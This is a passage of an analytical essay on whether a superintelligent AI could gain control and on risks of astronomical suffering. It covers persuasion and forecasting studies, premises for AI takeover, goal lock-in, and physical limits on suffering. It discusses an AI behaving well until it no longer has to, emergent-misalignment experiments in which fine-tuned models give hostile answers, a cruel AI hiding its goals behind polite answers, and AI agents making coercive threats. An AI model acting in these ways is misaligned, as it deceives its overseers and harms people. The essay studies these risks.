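Around 1950, John von Neumann hoped to steer unstable systems with small pushes in the right places. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, explain how a method published in 1990 by Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proved him largely right. Freeman Dyson had objected in lectures he gave in 1985 that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns it into some other chaotic motion.

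A chaotic system keeps passing close to motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These motions are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes near it, and then adjusts a setting slightly so that the next step lands on the chosen motion. It measures and corrects again at each step.

The standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes by the rule

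x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

When r is 3.8, the sequence is chaotic. The rule leaves the value x = 1 − 1/3.8 ≈ 0.737 unchanged, but a small error there changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. Suppose x is too high by 0.0001. Without a correction, the next value would be too low by 0.00018. Raising r by 0.00093, or 0.024 per cent, for that one step adds 0.00018 to the next value and cancels the error.

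In Dubé and Després's simulation, the controller never changed r by more than 0.1 per cent. It held the sequence at the fixed value for 2,000 steps, then in repeating cycles of two, four, five and seven values for 2,000 steps each. The method also works on real equipment. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists systems that experimenters have controlled, including a metal ribbon swaying in a magnetic field, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

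Waiting for the system to come close enough can take thousands of steps, but Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that small pushes can also send a chaotic system quickly to a chosen target, even with some noise. The controller still has to keep measuring the system. By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, holding x near 0.737 requires at least log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85, bits of information at every step. If the controller stops measuring, an error of 0.0001 grows to 0.1 in about a dozen steps.

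The laboratory successes involve systems with few important variables and no opponent. One reader of Heninger and Johnson observed that a rival with a tighter feedback loop can cancel a controller's pushes with much less intelligence, and can make itself harder to steer by basing its decisions on random numbers. Dubé and Després report that early excitement about controlling brains gave way to scepticism, since brains are noisy and aren't chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

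### Forecasting and persuading people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think humans are close to the limit at forecasting and persuasion, two tasks an agent would need to do to control people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans working in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, which no forecaster or persuader can remove. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, for example about how much to allow for human impatience.

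Forecasting tournaments usually rank entrants by Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the best AI model scored 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

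If AI only matched human forecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will clearly outperform them. Nobody knows how much forecasts can still improve, either. If an event has a true probability q, even a perfect forecaster's expected score is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 90 per cent and about 0.05 at 95 per cent. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so we can't tell whether 0.08 is close to the lowest achievable score.

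The evidence on persuasion is now much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

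| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments measurably beat the AI.

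The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. More speed would add little because the AI already writes faster than anyone can read. A superintelligence could do better only by choosing its words better, and the experiments don't show how much that would help.

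The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

These results make it hard to believe that humans are near the ceiling in persuasion generally. They are less relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy and often donate to charity willingly. The two had already raised this objection to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus.

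An AI could do a lot of harm even if it were no more persuasive than the best human fraudsters. They already talk people out of their life savings, and an AI with the same skill could run millions of such conversations at once.

Neither the forecasting tournaments nor the persuasion experiments measured lasting control of a person. A forecaster can predict an election correctly without having any power over it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

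Repeated conversations might prevent that decay, but none of these experiments included them. If the effect fades at a steady rate and each new conversation adds as much as the first, monthly conversations would eventually hold an attitude 60 to 75 points from where it started, which is most of the scale. Later conversations would almost certainly add less, because people tire of an argument and the most persuadable people will already have shifted. The true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to 75 points.

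A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that if unpredictable minds need continual correction, a nature retreat might be enough to end an AI's influence on someone. That works only for people who are free to leave. A prison controls where people are without changing their minds, and it needs little information about them because it relies mostly on walls to hold them.

### From intelligence to power

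On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine strongly superior to humans in even one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage. Spelled out, the argument that superior intelligence leads to control of the world's resources has four premises:

1. The agent is much better than its rivals at science, technology and planning.
2. It can use this advantage to acquire resources.
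3. Those resources help it to acquire more, faster than its rivals can.
4. Nobody can stop it in time.

The Spanish conquistadors, for example, overcame much larger societies with modest advantages in technology and strategy, and with the same kind of brain as their opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later.

But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted the Aztecs gone, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population before the final siege. Other expeditions with similar advantages failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland in Florida with about 300 men, only four of whom reached Mexico eight years later. The conquest is therefore weak evidence that intelligence made the difference. It does show that a small force can topple an empire quickly by exploiting its divisions, and an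 AI could look for human allies too.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first premise. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They consider chess an exception because speed matters so much that a human partner adds hardly anything to the machine, but they expect few important real-world tasks to be like that. Their argument depends on people having AI that is about as capable as the agent and works faithfully for them rather than sharing the agent's aims.

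Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on the second premise. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a very capable system need not have much of it. Its operators can give it access only to what a task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. The chess engines that play without a queen illustrate this, since skill can make up for only so much missing material. But operators also have reasons to hand over power. An AI that runs a factory is worth more to its owner than one that only gives advice, and competition rewards owners who check less. Narayanan and Kapoor expect instead that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for error-prone systems, but less so for a competent one that behaves well until it no longer has to.

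An agent's advantage compounds only if it keeps growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with a thousandth as much industry as the rest of the world and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every two years. It catches up after about 20 years. If the others copy its methods after five years and then grow just as fast, its share of the total stays below 0.6 per cent. An early lead therefore matters less than how long the agent can keep its methods secret or stop others from using them.

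The fourth premise seems the most doubtful to people who expect rival AIs of similar ability and the most obvious to pessimists, largely because they imagine different opponents. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay said that clever people can't dominate others because people nearly as clever stop them, and that this protection disappears when the gap is wide enough. If several AI systems of similar ability exist, each may face opponents close to its own level. Destruction is also easier than control, so opponents who can't take over the agent's power stations may still be able to wreck them. But the agent can do the same to them, so this favours whoever strikes first or has less to lose.

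None of the four premises contradicts physical law. The argument is strongest for an agent that has a wide lead, faces divided opponents and already runs much of the economy. It is weakest for an agent that starts in a few rented data centres among rivals of its own kind.

### Control across distance

Even an agent with no rivals left on Earth would have trouble governing other star systems. News of a problem at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take 4.2 years to arrive, and the reply would take another 4.2. By then, rebels who doubled their industry every year would have over 300 times as much of it. Since the agent can't correct a problem it hasn't yet learned about, local machines would have to make most decisions, using goals that their makers fixed before departure.

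An AI would have a reason to keep those goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an agent judges every plan by its current goals, including plans to modify itself or build a successor, so it will generally try to ensure that its successors share them. If such an agent also beat its competitors and prevented humans from interfering, the result could be lock-in, a state in which some goals or institutions persist for a very long time and resist change.

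*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift because their leaders die, successors want different things, and each generation interprets the founding documents differently. An AI system can store a complete digital copy of itself. Later systems can compare themselves with the original, undo any changes, and run the original again to see how it would have decided a new case.

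Error correction makes the storage itself very reliable. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a machine compares all the copies and resets every bit to the majority value. With three copies, an error becomes permanent only if at least two copies of a bit flip in the same year, and the probability of that is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03 per cent. With 41 copies, at least 21 must flip, and the probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻³¹. A description of 10¹⁴ bits, one for each connection in a human brain, would have only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of a single lasting error in a trillion years. Each star system could keep its own 41 copies, so the checks wouldn't have to wait for signals from other stars.

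The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the program that compares them, or an enemy who corrupts them all at once, could defeat 41 copies as easily as three. If such a failure happens about once every million years on average, adding copies won't make it rarer.

Storing a goal exactly also doesn't settle how to apply it to situations that nobody imagined when it was written. Waking the original system to ask it helps only if it can understand the new situation. The more it has to learn first, the more that learning may change its judgment, and the more power whoever chooses what to tell it has. Two colonies with identical originals could give them different accounts of history and get different answers.

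The designers would have to give the AI the goals they intended, because error correction preserves a mistaken goal as faithfully as a correct one. The system would also have to stay strong enough to enforce its goals against rebels, rivals and any aliens it met. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely assume a dominant institution and AI that reliably does what it is meant to do. Given both, very long lock-in looks feasible, but their argument doesn't show that anyone is likely to achieve both.

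## How much suffering physics would permit

An agent that could keep its goals fixed for a trillion years could also keep minds in misery for that long, if its goals gave it a reason to. Physics limits how many minds it could run and for how long, and both limits are fairly easy to calculate. It is much harder to say how badly a single mind could suffer, because nobody has a good unit for suffering.

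### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Definitions differ in what they compare that scale with. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a 2016 definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which requires suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning large compared with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth so far. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, requires suffering that exceeds current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming doesn't qualify, even though it kills some 70 billion land animals a year.

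These definitions can give different answers. Suppose suffering rose to a thousand times today's level and stayed there. That would pass Baumann's threshold immediately. Sotala and Gloor compare against the total suffering of the past. If today's level had held for the roughly 500 million years that animals have had brains, the new level would take 500,000 years to match that total. Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, the increase might never count if we already expected the future to contain far more suffering.

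The comparison with the past is the easiest to check against physics, because it needs no forecast. Living things capture roughly 10¹⁴ watts of sunlight, or about 1.6 × 10³⁰ joules over 500 million years, and only a small part of that energy powered animals' nervous systems. The Sun gives off the full amount in 70 minutes. So if a machine needs no more energy to suffer than an animal does, an agent that used one millionth of the Sun's output to produce suffering would pass the total for all of Earth's history within about 130 years.

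Sotala and Gloor distinguish the scale of a bad outcome (how many minds it affects) from its severity (how badly off each one is). For one person, a stolen car is endurable, death is worse, and long torture followed by death is worse still. They argue that whole civilisations could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. As evidence that people consider some fates worse than death, they cite a survey in which most of the severely ill hospital patients said this of being bedridden or of depending on a feeding tube. They concede that the patients were judging these conditions before experiencing them.

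An outcome can be astronomically bad even if most minds are happy. If one mind in a million suffers in a population of 10²⁵, then 10¹⁹ minds suffer, over a billion times the number of people alive today. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from what they call a net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. A planet with six billion miserable people and four billion happy ones would be a net suffering outcome, but not an astronomical one.

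The total amount of suffering can be written as

S = N × T × I

where N is the number of suffering minds, T is how long they suffer and I is the average intensity. Multiplying these together assumes that suffering adds up across minds, which many people reject. They think no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person's torture, and for them the three factors have to stay separate.

### The number of minds

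The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, divided by the 20 watts that a human brain uses, gives

N = 3.8 × 10²⁶ / 20 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

brain-equivalents. Sotala and Gloor cite an earlier estimate by Bostrom of 10²⁵ minds per star. If past human lives averaged 30 years, this many minds would get through as much experience in five microseconds as all the people who have ever lived.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, more cautiously assumes that digital minds would get one per cent of the Sun's power and arrives at 10²³. Scaling that up to every star in the Milky Way gives 10³⁴, and to the galaxies within reach about 10⁴⁴. He offers these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

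The brain's 20 watts is not a physical minimum, so better hardware would raise the number. How far depends on how much computing a mind takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating this. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does. At that rate, and with ten bit erasures per operation, the Sun could power these numbers of minds:

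| Hardware | Watts per mind | Minds |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips in a large cluster, as used | 3,800 | 10²³ |
| Rubin chips at their rated speed | 110 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Something as efficient as a brain | 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| An ideal computer at Landauer's limit and room temperature | 0.00003 | 10³¹ |

Present chips are thus within a few orders of magnitude of the brain on this measure. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain. At the top of that range, the figures for chips and for the ideal computer would fall a hundredfold. Losses in the solar collectors would lower every figure by another factor of three or four, and reversible computing could raise the figure for the ideal computer.

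### Whether a computation can suffer

All of these figures measure computing power, and they can be converted into numbers of suffering minds only if the right kind of computation can feel, which is disputed.

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives the best-known argument that a machine can feel. If one neuron in somebody's brain were replaced with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals, so the person would behave the same way and say that nothing had changed. The other neurons could then be replaced one at a time. If the finished machine felt nothing, then either one particular chip switched the feeling off, or the feeling faded while the person went on insisting that it hadn't. Both seem odd, which suggests that feeling depends on what the parts do rather than what they are made of.

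The philosopher John Searle accepted the second of these odd possibilities, that a person's experience might shrink to nothing during the replacement while the behaviour continued unchanged. He also pointed out that a simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why a simulation of a brain should be different. Other critics think that feelings depend on having a living body to regulate, which no program has. The replacement argument assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but neurons also respond to hormones and to chemical changes in the fluid around them.

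Baumann lists integrated information theory among three theories of consciousness that allow for artificial sentience in principle. But the theory's developers hold that consciousness depends on a machine's physical wiring, not its program. On their account, an ordinary digital computer would feel practically nothing even while running a perfect simulation of a brain, though special hardware wired like a brain might feel a great deal.

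No experiment could easily settle whether the simulated brain has feelings, because it would report the same ones either way. The same difficulty affects attempts to count digital minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many there will be in the coming decades by counting AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. This gives the number of candidates for moral concern, some or all of which may feel nothing.

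The replacement argument seems strong enough to make it a serious possibility that a close copy of a brain could suffer. It gives much less reason to think so of a program that matches the brain's abilities by some other method, and engineers would probably have to use other methods to get anywhere near Landauer's limit. We therefore have the least reason to think that the largest numbers in the table are counts of minds that can suffer.

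If only living tissue can feel, the limit is lower but still enormous. Newberry estimates that the Sun could support about 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹) biological humans, 2.5 billion times the present population. Baumann adds that even without digital minds, people could spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets.

### How long it could last

Energy limits the number of minds multiplied by how long they run more directly than it limits either one alone. A joule runs one brain-equivalent for a twentieth of a second, or two for half as long. Speeding a mind up doesn't avoid this limit, because the power it needs rises in proportion.

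A convenient unit is therefore the mind-year, meaning one mind for one year. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years as a normal star, its light could support 10³⁵ mind-years at 20 watts per mind. All the matter in the reachable universe could supply the energy for roughly 10¹²² bit erasures, or about 3 × 10⁹⁸ mind-years at 10¹⁶ erasures per second for each mind. No real machine could get close to this figure, because it is calculated for computers that run at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

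Both totals are finite, so suffering could not go on forever unless dark energy fades, and perhaps not even then.

The energy limit, though, gives a single mind almost no protection. Running one brain-equivalent for a trillion years takes 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules, the amount humanity now uses in one year.

### How intense it could be

No known law of physics sets a maximum intensity of suffering, but any particular mind probably has one. The Bekenstein bound limits a mind of a given size and energy to a finite number of distinguishable states. If the badness of an experience depends on the mind's physical states, then at least one sequence of states of a given length must be the worst. We can't infer from this how bad that experience would be, and a bigger mind might be able to suffer more.

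Human pain seems to level off. In the 1940s, researchers at Cornell focused heat on volunteers' skin and found 21 distinguishable steps between the first hint of pain and the point where more heat no longer hurt more. Sotala and Gloor think that future technology might produce states of mind worse than anything our biology allows. In the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman likewise argues that our experience may mislead us about what intensities are possible. Knutsson (2017), who criticises most of the post, doesn't dispute that someone could build beings that feel more pain and pleasure than humans can.

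The most intense pain humans can feel is probably not a physical limit, because pain only had to be strong enough to keep animals away from danger as it evolved. This doesn't tell us whether pain could be twice as intense or a million times. One argument for a ceiling is that extreme pain already takes up all of a person's attention and can't take up more, though a mind with a greater capacity for attention might have a higher ceiling.

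One of the main proposals for measuring pleasure and pain is to count distinguishable steps, but Knutsson doubts that this would capture what matters. An engineer could perhaps design a mind that distinguishes a million steps of discomfort, and we might still not think it suffered more than a person in agony. Without a better unit, nobody can put a number on I, so nobody can calculate a maximum for S.

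### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same energy

Brains use much of their energy for seeing, moving and remembering, so a machine designed only to suffer might produce more suffering per joule than a brain does. Shulman calls such a machine *dolorium*, and its counterpart for pleasure *hedonium*. He expects the most pleasure hedonium could produce per joule to equal the most pain dolorium could. He argues that if pain and pleasure need connections to awareness, memory and decisions, they need the same ones. A deadly injury may cause more pain than sex causes pleasure, but he attributes that to evolution, since an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from mating once. A designer maximising either feeling would have no such reason to favour pain.

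Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy. He added that stimulating a nerve can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. If painful states are disordered and pleasant ones are ordered, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman answered that pain goes with disorder in animals only because evolution made it a signal of damage, and that artificial minds need not work this way.

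Shulman's argument seems stronger, because the count of states affects how likely a random state is to be pleasant, but not how much energy it takes to run a chosen one. Picking out a single design that takes 10¹⁴ bits to describe requires at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules at Landauer's limit, and the designer has to use that energy only once. Branwen's point is stronger for a mind that is pleased only when the outside world really is as it wants it to be, because someone then has to arrange the world that way.

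Knutsson thinks the equation H = D may not mean anything. He compares it to asking whether a machine could produce more units of fear per joule than units of pride, when nobody has said what one unit of either is. He also points out that the equation concerns efficiency, not intensity, so the machine with the most pain per joule might contain an enormous number of mild pains. Even if H = D, the machine that suffers could be easier to design.

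In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding asks why anyone should start by assuming symmetry. On some views, which go back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain and disturbance are gone. No pleasure would then match the worst agony, and H = D would make little sense.

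We can't tell from physics which of them is right. Landauer's limit depends on how many bits a machine erases and not on what the bits represent, so a program that records a penalty of ten need not use more energy than one that records a reward of ten. If pain and pleasure differ only in something like the sign of that number, Shulman is right, but nobody knows whether they do. There is no known physical reason why producing suffering would take unusually large or small amounts of resources.

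### Two scenarios against the limits

The common fear that a machine could torment a living person forever is wrong, at least if dark energy is constant, but known physics would allow the torment to last a very long time. A human body uses about 100 watts, so feeding one for a trillion years would take as much energy as humanity now uses in five years. Nobody knows how to keep a body alive for anything like that long, and the oldest person on record died at 122, but no known law forbids repairing one indefinitely.

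The agent might copy the person's brain into a computer instead. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. But a living brain does contain the information a copy would need. Whether the copy would be the same person or somebody else with the same memories is a philosophical question. An ordinary human memory also couldn't hold a trillion years of experience, so unless the agent enlarged it, the victim would remember only a tiny part of what had happened.

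The other fear is that a machine could torment everyone in history. Energy limits don't rule this out. Newberry puts the number of people who have ever lived at around 100 billion. At 20 watts each, their minds would need two terawatts, a tenth of the power humanity uses now. A Dyson swarm could run 200 trillion times as many minds.

The agent could not reconstruct most of the dead, because they left too little information. It could try creating every person who fits the surviving records, which would include the right one, but each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of candidates. With only 410 such facts missing, a single dead person would have more than 10¹²³ candidates, which is more than the number of bits the agent could erase using the energy of all the matter in the reachable universe. However, no known law of physics would stop it from making 100 billion new people who merely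 resembled the dead and tormenting them.

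## What could cause extreme suffering, and how likely the causes are

A Dyson swarm could power vast numbers of suffering minds just as easily as happy ones or computers that feel nothing. Something has to lead an agent to create or tolerate suffering. Baumann groups the possible causes by who, if anyone, wants the suffering. Incidental suffering is a side effect of an agent pursuing something else, while agential suffering is deliberate. Natural suffering, such as that of a starving wild animal, involves no powerful agent.

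Baumann worries least about natural suffering. Nobody has found any sign of life beyond the Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that planets without technology could still have animals, but a superintelligence would not cause their suffering. Baumann also warns that the causes he lists may together account for only a small part of the risk, since others may be impossible to foresee.

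### Suffering as a by-product

Farmers keep hens in cages because it produces cheaper eggs, not because they enjoy it. Sotala and Gloor treat factory farming and the Atlantic slave trade as precedents for suffering on a much larger scale. Better ships let traders carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery, so technology doesn't reliably reduce suffering.

A superintelligence might do something similar with its workers. Evolution used pain to steer animals away from harm, which suggests that pain may be a simple way to control behaviour. An agent that needs billions of robots or programs might build them to feel pain for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, because they depended on one another, but a ruler with no equals would have no such need for it. Sotala and Gloor call these workers suffering subroutines. For them to exist in astronomical numbers, five things have to be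 true:

1. Some agent or civilisation gains control of enormous resources.
2. Its workers are the kind of thing that can suffer.
3. Workers that suffer do the job better or more cheaply than workers that don't.
4. Whoever is in charge won't pay for the painless version.
5. Nobody changes the arrangement later.

The third condition is the most doubtful. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and give up cruel methods once they have more efficient ones. Machines have replaced much forced labour, and meat grown from cells may one day replace factory farms. An agent with far better engineering than ours would have many more designs to choose from, and there is no obvious reason why the most efficient one should involve suffering.

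Some medical evidence suggests that a warning signal can work without suffering. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala describes pain asymbolia, a condition that can follow a brain injury, in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. He admits his optimism about separating warning signals from suffering is mostly intuition. He contrasts it with Brian Tomasik's view that any negative feedback may involve some suffering, in which case no system that learns from mistakes could avoid it. If Tomasik is right, suffering would be much more common, but that is no reason to think each case would be severe.

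Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the agent's goals, and even an agent that wants to maximise happiness might not accept a delay to avoid causing suffering. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian agent that takes this literally and uses workers that suffer because designing painless ones would take longer. But even a million-year delay would barely reduce the number of galaxies the agent could reach, so an agent that cared at all about its workers could wait until it had designed painless ones.

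If many agents compete, one that spends resources on its workers' comfort may lose to one that doesn't. Bostrom raises the possibility that anxious or unhappy minds will be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects copied brains that spend most of their time working to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this requires the productive minds to also be happy.

An agent could also cause suffering to learn something. It might simulate people to study human psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate how often rivals arise on other planets. If the simulations were detailed enough, the people and animals in them might feel what happened to them. Bostrom calls harming such simulated minds *mind crime*. But an agent often won't need that much detail. The AI weather models forecast well partly because they leave out small, fast processes, and an agent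 can often predict how a crowd will behave without modelling every brain in it. A simulation is also useful only until it answers the agent's question, although an agent with spare energy might run many simulations to answer different questions.

Baumann and others list violent games with characters that can feel as another possible cause of extreme suffering. A player may kill thousands of characters in one game, so the victims could far outnumber the players. However, the characters only have to look frightened, and scripted characters that run on a phone can do that. A character that actually felt fear might need as much computing as a brain.

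People who value untouched nature might also spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. To cause suffering on an extreme scale, they would have to want wild animals on a vast number of planets, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the incentives for that might be relatively weak.

### Cruelty by people in power

Some people enjoy hurting others, and many more believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) tend to occur together. People who would enjoy causing suffering may therefore be unusually good at getting power. With an obedient superintelligence, they would no longer need officials who have their own aims, so this danger grows if engineers succeed in making AI do what its owner wants.

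Whether a cruel ruler would cause suffering on an astronomical scale is less clear. Torturing all eight billion people alive for a century would cause 8 × 10¹¹ person-years of suffering, about a quarter of the time that all past humans have lived if their lives averaged 30 years. To exceed all the suffering in the Earth's history, animals included, the ruler would probably have to copy minds or keep victims alive for far longer. Most tyrants have wanted to hurt particular enemies and rule everyone else. Retribution is a more worrying motive than sadism because more people approve of it, and someone who thinks a crime deserves endless punishment has a reason to keep the criminal alive.

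Sotala and Gloor describe another route, in which the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, each person could have two and a half. If only one person in a million chose to fill their galaxies with victims, that would be 8,000 people and 20,000 galaxies. Sotala and Gloor consider widespread cruelty practically guaranteed under such an arrangement. But the scenario depends on one very careless decision, and a rule against torture, enforced by the same superintelligence, would prevent the cruelty.

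### Models that turn hostile after narrow training

An AI system might also become malevolent without anyone intending it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives its users, not just about code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

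Training a model on risky financial advice has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this training raised the rate of misaligned answers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

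The experimenters then tried to reverse the damage by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They took a pattern for honesty from the model before the harmful training. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, above its starting level, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the hostility is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They could partly predict which questions it would answer badly from its internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests that the training builds on tendencies the model already has. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no good way to teach the narrow task equally well with less harm to the model's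 other answers.

Hostile answers don't show that a model has a stable goal. An agent with such a goal would pursue it across tasks, make plans and sacrifices for it, and resist attempts to change it, and these experiments didn't test for any of that. Even after the harmful training, nearly 60 per cent of Llama's answers were not misaligned, and a simple intervention removed 40 to 50 per cent of the misaligned ones. The hostile answers also mostly resemble those of a stock villain who wants power or gives dangerous advice, rather than those of an agent that wants as much suffering as possible. But a capable agent with a cruel goal would have reason to answer politely, so questionnaires can't rule one out. The experiments do show that developers can unintentionally make a model broadly worse, which makes accidental malevolence somewhat more plausible.

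### Threats between powerful agents

An agent that doesn't care about suffering might create it to pressure an agent that does. Suppose agent A demands 10 units of resources from agent B and threatens to create suffering minds if B refuses. Carrying out the threat would use one unit of A's resources, and B would consider the result as bad as losing 30 units.

If B refuses, A gains nothing by going ahead, so B has reason to doubt the threat. A can remove the doubt by committing itself in advance, for example with a machine that it can't switch off. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will give in, the commitment is worth

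0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 units

to A. But if A is right about the odds, the machine will create the suffering one time in five, although neither agent wanted that.

B can protect itself with a policy of never giving in. If A knows about the policy, making the threat is worth −1 to A, so A has no reason to make it. The defence fails if A doesn't believe B, or if A committed itself to the threat before learning about the policy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the well-studied causes of war between rational people would also apply to very capable AI systems. These include private information about each side's strength and agreements that nobody can enforce.

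However, both sides lose when a threat goes wrong, which gives them a strong incentive to find a better way to bargain. AI systems may be able to inspect each other's code, which would make promises and bluffs much easier to check. A also has to convince B that the minds can feel. If B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, it will treat the threat as equivalent to losing 3 units, and will keep its 10 units. But A could make up for B's doubt by threatening to create ten times as many minds.

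These threats work only on an agent that cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against giving an AI the simple backup goal of reducing suffering in case its main goal fails. If other superintelligences exist, they could then control that AI by causing suffering or threatening to.

### Near misses and the sign error of 2019

An agent that knows exactly what people value also knows what they would hate most. Sotala and Gloor use V for an AI's representation of human values. An AI built to maximise V needs only a small change to maximise −V instead, a mistake that an AI with no knowledge of people could not make.

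OpenAI once made a harmless version of this mistake, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes. Its researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. To keep the text natural, they subtracted a penalty when it moved too far from what the original model would have written:

reward = rating − β × distance

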